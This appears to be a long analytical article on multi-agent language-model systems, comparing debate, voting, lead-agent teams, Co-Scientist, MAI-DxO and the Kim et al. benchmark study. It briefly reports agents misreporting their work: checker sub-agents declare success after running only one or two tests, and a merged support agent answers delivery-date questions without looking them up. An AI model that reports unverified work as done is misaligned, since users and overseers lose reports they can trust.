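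Comparing debate with a single copy of the model is a weak test, because debate produces many more answers. A fairer comparison is with self-consistency, which asks one model the same question several times and takes the majority answer. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right seven times in ten, and its attempts are independent. The majority of three attempts is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%, and the majority of nine is right about 90% of the time. The real gain is smaller because a model often repeats its mistakes, but it requires no discussion.

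*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports that a debate among three agents was only slightly more accurate than a vote over three answers. Each agent answered more than once, however, so the debate produced more than three answers. When the vote used as many answers as the whole debate, it was significantly more accurate. On this account, debate is mainly an indirect way of finding the answer a model gives most often.

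Later experiments mostly support the objection. *Debate or Vote* (2025) concludes that most of the gain from debate comes from voting. In one of its tests, voting alone raised a small model's average score on seven benchmarks from 72% to 77%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three sets of questions. Debate had no advantage over a vote among nine answers, the number that three agents produce in three rounds.

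Long debates also seem to be a poor use of computation. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy in mixed teams rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat through five. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that additional rounds reduced accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Reading one another's answers may not help the agents either. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that only reread and revised their own work did at least as well as debaters on difficult exam questions.

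Debate sometimes does better than voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer unstated features of products from their pictures and descriptions. Two agents that debated for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote over ten separate answers and 85.7% for a single answer. The gain over voting was small, but both methods used the same number of calls. Debaters can point out evidence that another agent missed, such as the size of a package, whereas a vote repeats any error most of the answers share.

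Debate is also more likely to work when the participants make different mistakes. In ReConcile, another 2023 system inspired by Minsky, different language models hold a round-table discussion and vote, and more confident votes count for more. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, ReConcile's designers found that using different models was critical to its performance. This agrees with Minsky's case for combining parts that work in different ways, because copies of one model lack that variety.

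### A robot with no module in charge

The systems of 2023 resembled organisations of people more than parts of one mind. In *A Concurrent Modular Agent*, Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) put the modules inside a single robot and called the result a practical realisation of Minsky's theory. The robot, ALTER3, is a humanoid with 43 air-powered actuators. It runs 20 modules at once, most of which call a language model. One module describes the camera image, another predicts what will happen next, and three converse with one another so that the robot does more than react to visitors.

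The modules work without a coordinator, sending one another messages and storing text in a shared database from which any module can retrieve what is relevant to it. This arrangement resembles a blackboard system without Hearsay-II's scheduler. A higher layer monitors the other modules, reports on the state of the whole system and can rewrite their instructions, a role similar to that of Minsky's B-brain. The researchers also removed the central coordinator from Plantbot, a living plant connected to a wheeled robot. In the first version, one module gathered the output of all the others and determined what the robot did, but that module now handles only conversation with people.

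ALTER3 spent about 14 hours among visitors at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. The researchers logged when each module produced an output. Some modules ran continuously, while others switched on and off depending on the reports and stored memories. The researchers published samples of the robot's writing, including an autobiography that one module kept updating. In it, the robot considers a suggestion from one of the three conversing modules to juggle flaming torches.

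Maruyama and colleagues suggest that self-awareness might arise from simple processes interacting in this way. The autobiography is weak evidence for that, because a language model was told to write one. The log shows that 20 modules can run together for hours without a central controller, but the researchers did not score the robot on any task, compare it with a single agent in the same body, or switch modules off to test the claim that the rest would carry on.

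## Lead agents with sub-agents in working systems, 2024 to 2026

ALTER3 ran without a coordinator, but many commercial systems of the same period had one. In the arrangement they adopted, a lead agent starts sub-agents much as it calls a search engine. It writes each sub-agent a task and gets back a report, without reading the work behind it.

A lead agent can choose how many sub-agents to use for each request, and each sub-agent can plan its own work, unlike in MetaGPT, where roles are fixed.

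The lead also has much less to read. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs one order's status while it diagnoses a technical fault. The customer's order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault. A sub-agent can read the history and pass on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. This works when it is clear in advance what the sub-agent should look for.

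### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature of its Claude models that searches the web and a user's documents and writes a report. One test question asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The system handles such a question in five steps:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context window. The window held 200,000 tokens, and a longer record would lose some of its contents, possibly including the plan.
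2. The lead starts several sub-agents, usually three to five at once, and gives each a part of the question.
3. Each sub-agent searches, considers after every result what is still missing, and adjusts its next search.
4. The lead combines the reports. If something is missing, it starts more sub-agents or changes its approach.
5. A separate citation agent compares the finished report with the documents and adds a source for each claim.

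The team found the correct names. A single agent, which ran its searches one after another, did not.

Early versions delegated badly because the lead wrote short tasks such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both studied 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then had the lead give every sub-agent an objective, a report format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task.

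The lead was also poor at judging how much work a question needed, and once started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. The lead still chose the subtasks itself, but the engineers added rules to its instructions about how many agents to use. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten sub-agents.

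Parallel work cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. It could have saved more time, but the lead waited for every sub-agent in a batch to finish before it continued, so one slow search delayed the whole system. While it waited, the lead also could not redirect a sub-agent that had gone wrong. For long results such as code, Anthropic recommends that sub-agents save their work to files and send the lead only a reference. Other agents can then read the original instead of the lead's summary, much as Hearsay-II's specialists read one another's results from the blackboard.

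### What the extra tokens bought

Anthropic built a team of agents with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents. On an internal test, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 40 to about 76, but Anthropic didn't publish the score of either system. The gain can't have come from a stronger model, since the sub-agents ran on a weaker one.

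The team's advantage may well have come from more computation. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The team did not necessarily cost more, because Opus 4 then cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4. If the Sonnet sub-agents used nine tenths of the team's tokens and the Opus lead used the rest, the team would have cost about as much as a single Opus agent.

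Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that teams of agents work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem.

This finding has two possible explanations. A single agent might do as well as a team if it kept searching until it had used as many tokens. Or it might waste the extra tokens because its context window fills up and it loses track of what it has found, whereas every sub-agent starts with an empty window. Anthropic's engineers favoured the second explanation, but they did not report testing a single agent with the team's token budget and a good way to summarise its work so far, which would decide between the two. A better model could also reduce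 the need for extra tokens. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Willison (2025) had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the complication, since one careful prompt usually gave a useful result. After reading the post, he wrote that he was "sold" and that the main benefit was getting around the 200,000-token limit.

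### Google's Co-Scientist

Sub-agents in the research system differ mostly in their assignments. Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses, gives its agents permanent specialities and comes closer to the idea of modules that propose and a supervisor that integrates. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a supervisor and six kinds of specialised agent, all based on Google's Gemini models:

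| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Generation | Proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among scientists |
| Reflection | Criticises hypotheses and checks them against published research |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in a tournament |
| Evolution | Refines hypotheses |
| Proximity | Judges how closely hypotheses are related |
| Meta-review | Analyses the results as a whole |

A scientist states a goal and any constraints in ordinary language, and can add ideas or criticism at any time. The supervisor interprets the goal, queues tasks and decides how much computation each kind of agent receives. Its job is closer to that of Hearsay-II's scheduler than to that of the Lisbon trip's coordinator, which wrote the itinerary from the others' proposals. The supervisor does not write the final hypothesis this way, and the tournament does much of the integration.

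The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The difference between two hypotheses' ratings gives the expected probability that the higher-rated one will win. A 200-point lead gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and a surprising result moves more points than an expected one. Under a common chess setting, the higher-rated hypothesis would gain about 8 points for a win here, and the lower-rated one would gain about 24.

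In Co-Scientist, the Ranking agent decides each match between two hypotheses by simulating a scientific debate about them. The patterns of wins and losses then guide the next round of proposals. Gottweis and colleagues found that the debates gave better rankings than a simpler prompt and reduced the model's tendency to favour a hypothesis because of its position in the text. In other tests that changed one component at a time, letting the Reflection agent search the literature prevented hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible, and the Evolution agent's revisions substantially improved quality.

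The ratings kept rising as the system ran. The researchers divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten groups by when they were created, and the latest groups had the highest ratings. On 15 difficult goals set by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's hypotheses were eventually rated higher than the experts' best guesses and the answers of single models, including OpenAI's o1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0.

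These results depend on Co-Scientist's own tournament, which a language model judges. A system that revises its proposals after seeing which ones win may win more often without its proposals getting better. Co-Scientist also used far more computation than the single models. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using much less, and Gottweis and colleagues did not report how well either would do if it wrote and compared hypotheses for as long.

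Human judges provide better evidence. Independent experts assessed hypotheses on 11 biomedical problems without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated Co-Scientist highest for novelty and impact, and preferred it overall. With only 11 problems, the size of its lead is uncertain.

Laboratories then tested some of its ideas:

- For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that doctors might use in a new way. Experts selected candidates, and several drugs and combinations killed cancer cells selectively in the laboratory at concentrations that are realistic in patients.
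- For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, it proposed new targets for treatment among the mechanisms that switch genes on and off. Experiments on small liver-like tissues grown from human cells showed significant effects against scarring.
- For the spread of antibiotic resistance, researchers asked how a family of mobile genetic elements comes to be present in many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed that the elements attach themselves to the tails of different viruses, which the researchers had already discovered but not yet published.

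Experts took part in all three projects, and leaders of the laboratories co-wrote the paper. The experiments show that the system can produce hypotheses worth testing. They do not measure how much its division into agents contributed, because no laboratory tested an equal number of hypotheses from a single model. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may still fail in patients.

### Microsoft's panel of doctors

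Microsoft did publish a score for the same model working alone. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark. The diagnostician starts with a short description of the patient and must request every further detail or test result. Each visit and test has a price.

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) simulates a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities, and another chooses the tests that best distinguish among them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After conferring, the panel asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

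The main results, with OpenAI's o3 as the model, were as follows:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | about $3,000 |
| o3 alone | 79% | about $7,900 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 80% | about $2,400 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 86% | about $7,200 |

Microsoft emphasised that its system was four times as accurate as the doctors. But o3 alone was nearly as accurate as the panel, so the model accounts for almost all of that difference. The doctors also had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, which they would normally use.

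The panel's main contribution was to cut the cost of diagnosis by about 70% compared with o3 alone, with no loss of accuracy. This figure covers medical care, not computation. One panel member's only job was to question spending, and the comparison does not show whether o3 alone would have saved as much with equally detailed instructions to be economical. Combining several runs of the panel on each case raised accuracy about seven percentage points above o3 alone, but a fairer comparison would be with a vote among several runs of o3.

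o3 played all five doctors, so they had no expertise that o3 alone lacked. Giving them separate jobs may still have helped by making sure that one of them brought up cost, or a rival diagnosis, before every decision.

### Cognition's case against teams

The day before Anthropic described its research system, Cognition, which makes the software-writing agent Devin, published the opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Cognition's Walden Yan argued that teams of agents were fragile because their members did not know enough about one another's work.

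Yan gave the example of building a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between pipes. The lead asks one sub-agent to make the background and another to make the bird. The first misunderstands and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that looks out of place and moves wrongly. The lead then has to combine two pieces that do not fit.

Sending each sub-agent the original request would prevent only some misunderstandings, because every action involves decisions that nobody wrote down. The sub-agent that draws the first pipe also chooses a style, scale and colours, which another sub-agent working at the same time cannot see. Yan drew two principles from this: agents should share their full records of work, not only messages, and designers should assume that conflicting implicit decisions will produce bad results.

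The simplest design that satisfies both principles is a single agent with one continuous record. For tasks too long for one context window, Yan suggested using a second model to condense the record into its important events and decisions, and acknowledged that this is hard to do well.

The first principle conflicts with the main reason for having sub-agents, which is to let each one work with a small, clean context. If five sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens and share everything, each must hold 250,000 tokens, which is more than the context window of Anthropic's research system could hold.

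Yan argued from examples and experience rather than measurements, but Anthropic agreed with much of the argument. In its post, Anthropic advised against teams when all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and said that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. A few days later, Harrison Chase of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, explained the disagreement by noting that reading is easier to divide than writing. Agents that read different web pages rarely interfere with each other, but agents that write parts of the same program or report may make incompatible choices. This fits Anthropic's system, where sub-agents gathered information in parallel but only the lead agent combined it into an answer.

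Parallel writing has since worked when something other than conversation coordinated the agents' work. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini set 16 agents to work on shared code for a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Their compiler could eventually translate Linux, a large operating system. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Linux was a single huge test, so the agents all met the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then divided the task by using an established compiler for most of the files and the new one for a random selection, which let the agents work in parallel again on different faults.

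### From more sub-agents to fewer

As more companies built teams of agents, Anthropic's advice became more cautious. By April 2026 its guidance was that a team usually uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. Anthropic attributed the increase partly to messages and summaries, and partly to having to put the same background into several context windows. Teams also often took longer overall, despite working in parallel, because they did much more computation.

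The guide identified three situations in which a team consistently does better:

- Irrelevant material from one part of a task makes the agent worse at the rest.
- Parts of the task can run in parallel, which mainly makes a search more thorough.
- Specialisation helps, for example because an agent with 20 or more tools often picks the wrong one, or because two jobs need conflicting instructions.

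Outside these situations, Anthropic found that the overhead of coordinating agents usually outweighed the benefit. Some customers spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's instructions.

How a designer divides the work matters as much as whether to divide it. Anthropic recommends dividing it by the information each part needs instead of by the type of work. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why it made each choice, but research on Asian markets and research on European markets can go to separate agents. In one experiment, the sub-agents had roles much like MetaGPT's (planner, programmer, tester and reviewer) and used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

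Checking finished work is an exception. A sub-agent can run a program's tests without knowing how it was written, so not much can get lost in the handoff. But such checkers often run only one or two tests before declaring success, so Anthropic tells developers to require the full set. Anthropic's April 2026 guide adds that a checker with no explicit criteria will approve almost anything. The guide still recommends a lead with sub-agents as the starting point for developers who have already decided they need a team of agents.

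In September 2026 Anthropic published a design for shopping assistants in which one agent handles the main conversation, rather than separate sub-agents for finding products, discounts and returns. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据* explains that these jobs are hard to separate because a single return may require the order history, the current basket and the product catalogue, so sub-agents would either fetch the same data repeatedly or pass it back and forth.

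The design replaces most of the sub-agents with skills. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with supporting files, that an agent loads only when it needs them. Procedures that matter in at least a third of conversations stay in the agent's permanent instructions, and rarer ones become skills. The agent that loads the returns skill already has the whole conversation in its context window, so it doesn't need a summary. The design keeps sub-agents for self-contained research that would otherwise fill the window. If a company already has a separate agent for a strictly regulated service, the shopping assistant hands the customer over to that agent completely.

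智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026) reports that shopping baskets grew by up to 35% at retailers that used Anthropic's assistant. This figure is weak evidence about the choice of design, because it does not compare the assistant with a team of sub-agents.

Anthropic extended the advice to other business systems in an article by Diane Sarkis, dated October 22, 2026. The article recommends folding unneeded sub-agents into the main agent, after finding that many companies had modelled their teams of agents on their organisation charts, with one sub-agent for each department. One customer-facing system had about a dozen specialists, which made it slow and its tone inconsistent. In other proposed designs, Anthropic often judged that most of the structure handled work the model no longer needed help with. Clear instructions, four or five simple data-retrieval tools, and firm checks on the output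 would have covered most uses.

According to KIberblick, the article advises companies to collect about ten sample tasks with known good results, merge the most closely connected specialists first, and repeat every test after each change, rather than delete all their sub-agents at once. In one example that shows the need for testing, a support agent became faster after a merger but began to answer questions about delivery dates without looking them up. The shipping specialist had looked them up because its narrow job required it to.

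Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells the model and the tools for the conversion, and it did not name the customers or publish their scores. But other results also support the advice, including an October 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals AI. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a lead agent and parallel sub-agents on building whole programs from a description. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

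The gain was larger on hard tasks. Where a task came with a working copy of the program to imitate, Zhang found that adding one sentence telling a single agent to examine the copy first recovered most of the gain at a fraction of the cost. Sub-agents had helped largely because the single agent checked too little, and the gain shrank with a newer model that checked its work more. On long tasks, a single agent also made faster early progress when it periodically began a new session with an empty conversation than when it kept its old one.

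The teams also wrote code with more files and shorter functions, closer to the structure of the original programs. This is some evidence against Cognition's concern that agents writing code in parallel produce parts that don't fit together, at least for newer models and tasks with a detailed description.

### Teams of a thousand or more

For a few very large problems, developers used many more agents. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. These figures are not enough to determine how OpenAI organised the agents. A lead agent may have divided the proof into parts, or thousands of agents may have tried different approaches independently until one succeeded. The second arrangement would be closer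 to a very large search than to a society of specialists.

Anthropic disclosed that its thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a lead agent. The lead matters because Anthropic has found that agents coordinate poorly as equals.

Neither result included a single-agent comparison, and a fair one would be hard to arrange. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years at the same speed. Martin's thousand agents did up to 28,700 hours of work, or more than three years for one agent. Parallel work is a practical necessity at this scale, but researchers could still measure the value of coordination by having the same number of agents each attempt the whole problem alone, or by testing whether a smaller team needs less computation in total.

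## One agent against four kinds of team on six benchmarks

None of the very large teams was compared with a single agent. Kim and colleagues made that comparison with much smaller teams, built around three agents. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to four kinds of team, and tried to change only how the agents were organised.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The revised version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Its nine main models, all since surpassed by newer ones, are three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

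### The five arrangements

| Arrangement | How it works | Average turns per task | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does the whole task | 7.2 | 0% |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate directly with one another for three rounds | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns work to three sub-agents and combines their results, for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 285% |
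| Hybrid | The same, but the sub-agents can also exchange some messages | 44.3 | 515% |

A turn is one step of reasoning and response. The overhead figures here are based on turns, so the centralised team's overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%.

The independent team's final step put the three outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, because Kim and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of working in parallel. Its results therefore don't show how well three separate attempts and a majority vote would have done, although voting had matched or beaten debate in most earlier tests.

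The researchers report matching both the maximum number of rounds and the reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per task. If the tokens were equal, the single agent had about 670 per turn and the centralised team about 170, so each sub-agent could do much less reasoning before it acted.

Other figures suggest that the budgets were not equal. The listed settings allow the single agent ten rounds, but allow the three sub-agents of a centralised team up to 45 between them. The centralised team succeeded almost as often overall as the single agent (46.3% and 46.6%) but had about a third as many successes per token, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. The figures may still be compatible if the 4,800 figure includes only some of the tokens.

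*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audits nine studies of agent teams and classifies the matching of computation in this one as approximate. Under the rule it proposes for unequal comparisons, a benefit from coordination is ruled out if a single agent does at least as well as the team with no more computation, and a team's win is evidence of a benefit only if the single agent had at least as much. So if the teams in this study did use more computation, their losses are more reliable evidence than their gains.

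### From +81% to −50%

The centralised team's results, averaged over the models, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | Decentralised, +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | Decentralised, +9.2% |
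| WorkBench | Office jobs such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | Decentralised, +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

The 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is relative, and amounts to 28 percentage points. Finance Agent is also the only benchmark with large gains. All four kinds of team did much better than the single agent there, including the independent team at +57%, but much worse on PlanCraft. The average change over all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team was −0.3%.

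Some of the small differences probably mean nothing. Each configuration had 50 tasks on Finance Agent and 100 on PlanCraft, BrowseComp-Plus and WorkBench, but only 20 on each of the two software benchmarks. With 20 tasks, one result can easily be off by 20 percentage points. Averaging over several models reduces this error only partly, because they all attempted the same 20 tasks. The 1.6-point loss on SWE-bench Verified is well within that uncertainty, and even the larger loss on Terminal-Bench could be due to chance.

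### A wall and a merger

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by looking at what the agents did. One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall. The single agent looks up the recipe, which needs six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid, then moves the blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. This takes three turns, and each depends on the one before.

The coordinator of the centralised team divides the same job among three sub-agents. The first researches the recipe, the second checks the inventory and the third crafts the wall. Only the third is necessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can already see the inventory. Writing and reading the first two sub-agents' reports uses computation that could have gone into getting the crafting right.

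For a question about a merger, the single agent first searches the news and then company filings with the US financial regulator, without going into much depth. It spends its third to seventh turns following one lead after another and still doesn't cover enough ground. In the centralised team, one sub-agent looks into news and regulation, another reads the filings and a third assesses how the merger would affect operations. The coordinator combines their findings.

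The merger question is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. The sub-agent reading the filings can do most of its work without information about the news, and its report gives the coordinator new facts. The wall is not nearly decomposable, and messages about it mostly repeat what every agent can already see.

The researchers also estimated how much the messages between agents reduced uncertainty about whether the agents would succeed. On Finance Agent, a larger reduction went with a larger advantage over the single agent (a correlation of 0.71). On PlanCraft the correlation was 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance.

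Unequal computation could matter most in the merger example. Three sub-agents with more rounds can read more documents, and a single agent might have covered the same ground if it had continued for 20 or 30 turns. The study didn't test this. Unequal computation can't explain the PlanCraft result in the same way, because there the team took more turns and did worse.

Decomposability plausibly explains the results on these two benchmarks, but the study does not measure it independently. The study gives each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and suggests that teams help below about 0.40. However, Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) have almost the same score and had opposite results. The score is also based partly on how much teams hurt performance, which is the result it is supposed to predict.

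The number of tools doesn't explain the pattern well either. Kim and colleagues argue that coordination adds more overhead when a task has many tools. But the centralised team roughly matched the single agent on WorkBench, which has the most tools (16), and did much worse on Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest (two). The researchers suggest that a coordinator had little to contribute with so few tools. That may be true, but then a team is at a disadvantage both with many tools and with few. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of tools from the benchmarks' other differences.

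### Predicting the best arrangement

The researchers then fitted an equation that estimates a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success on the same benchmark, and measures of coordination such as overhead.

They judged the equation by its R², the share of the variation in success rates that it explains. They fitted it to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every configuration. The R² was 0.373, so most of the variation remained unexplained. They had reported 0.513 with only the first four benchmarks.

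A much simpler equation, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, did nearly as well. Its R² was 0.360, so the other 16 terms added just 0.013. The study also reports the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra terms and is better when lower. The full equation scored −236.3 and the simple one −238.8, so the simple one was slightly better by this measure.

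The coordination terms may add so little because of how the study measured them. Each arrangement has one value for overhead, one for error amplification and so on, which the equation uses for every model and benchmark. With five arrangements, there are only five values of each, and the equation can't separate the effect of a team's overhead from the effects of the arrangement's other features.

Kim and colleagues also report that the equation identifies the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for an equation that uses only the model's ability. An equation can rank arrangements correctly even when its estimates are poor. If it predicts success rates of 60% for a team and 50% for a single agent, and the true rates are 40% and 30%, both estimates are 20 points too high, but it still correctly ranks the team first.

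The 87% is evidence that the equation can predict which arrangement will work for a new model on a familiar kind of task. Google's announcement in January 2026 described the figure as applying to "unseen tasks", but the held-out configurations came from benchmarks the researchers had also used to fit the equation. For example, they fitted it to other models' results on Finance Agent before using it to choose an arrangement for a new model on that benchmark. When they left out a whole benchmark, they found success rates on it hard to predict.

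The equation failed to predict the best team for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, even on a familiar benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, with 56% success, but that team scored 39%, 44% and 40% and was not the best for any of them. The equation's 48% estimate for the centralised team was much closer to the actual scores of 48%, 44% and 48%.

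The centralised team beat the single agent with all three of these models, by 3, 8 and 14 percentage points. With the nine older models, its average advantage on the same benchmark was close to zero. So a better model doesn't always make a team less useful.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known rule is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is that as a single agent improves, it leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team's overhead remains.

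The rule comes from two terms in the equation. If *S* is the single agent's success, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, then adding agents changes the predicted success in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236 × *S*

This is positive when *S* is small and reaches zero at *S* = 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert that to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the first term runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second term is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

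The second term is also uncertain. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide less evidence than 260 independent tests would. When the researchers allowed for this, the second term was no longer statistically significant (its *p*-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105). They still call the threshold their best-supported finding, because the single agent's success remained significant on its own. But that term only shows that teams do well on the same tasks as a single agent, not that a team's advantage shrinks.

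The researchers tested the rule on eight models across the two software benchmarks, and in 15 of the 16 cases it correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent. But in each case they compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams had scored highest. With 20 tasks per score, the best of four teams will often beat a single agent by luck.

The separate scores for the centralised team are less favourable. In the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, the centralised team did better in five, equally well in two and worse in two. It did worse in all seven of the other cases. The rule was therefore much better at predicting where this kind of team would fail than where it would help.

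The benchmark averages show the same pattern. The single agent averaged below 45% on three benchmarks, and the centralised team scored substantially higher on only one of them, Finance Agent.

### A test with simulated customers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the threshold in customer service, which the original study had not covered. They used a benchmark in which another language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent must follow the company's policy and leave the database, or the customer's phone, in the right state.

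Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a centralised team of three. An orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed data, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. The test used six models and about 7,950 conversations. Yang and Shi published their plan for the analysis before running it.

Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their technical checks, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one. In two of them the single agent was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the team would win. It lost both:

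| Telephone company tasks | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% |

The rule still predicted the result correctly in ten of the 12 combinations that were clearly above or below 45%. But all ten were above 45%, and always predicting that the single agent would win would have been correct in all 12.

Most of the team's losses came from conversations that ran out of tokens, even though the limit was four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. Without a limit, the team matched the single agent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but used 5.5 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 nano, it still lost by 10 points.

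Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in the team. The orchestrator had no access to the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it often asked for tools that did not exist or gave the wrong details for them. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. A repair raised this to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers didn't repeat the main experiment with it. The results are therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against centralised teams in customer service generally.

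In the one combination where the team had tied, changing the model that played the simulated customer gave the team a 10-point advantage.

Yang and Shi also point out that chance alone can produce this kind of threshold. Suppose a single agent and a team would both succeed on 45% of tasks in the long run. If the single agent scored 30% in a short test by bad luck, the team would probably score higher and seem to help. If the single agent scored 60% by good luck, the team would probably score lower and seem to do harm. Gains below the threshold and losses above it would appear even though the team made no difference.

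To avoid this, they compared the team's gain with the single agent's scores at the other two companies. The gain still seemed to shrink as the model got better, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a steep decline or no decline.

Other research casts doubt on the idea that weak agents benefit most from working together. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that small models (7 or 8 billion weights) consistently got worse as the number of agents increased. A low score can mean either that the task is hard for a capable model or that the model is weak. A weak model may also be bad at dividing work and using the other agents' reports.

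### What the error figures measure

Google emphasised in its announcement that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. It described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result, and called the choice of arrangement a safety feature.

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 come from traces, the agents' records of their work. According to the revised study, they are estimates of how much extra work resulted from coordination failures. The decentralised team scored 7.8 and the hybrid team 5.1. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, since a team cannot fail 17 times as often as a single agent that already fails on about half its tasks.

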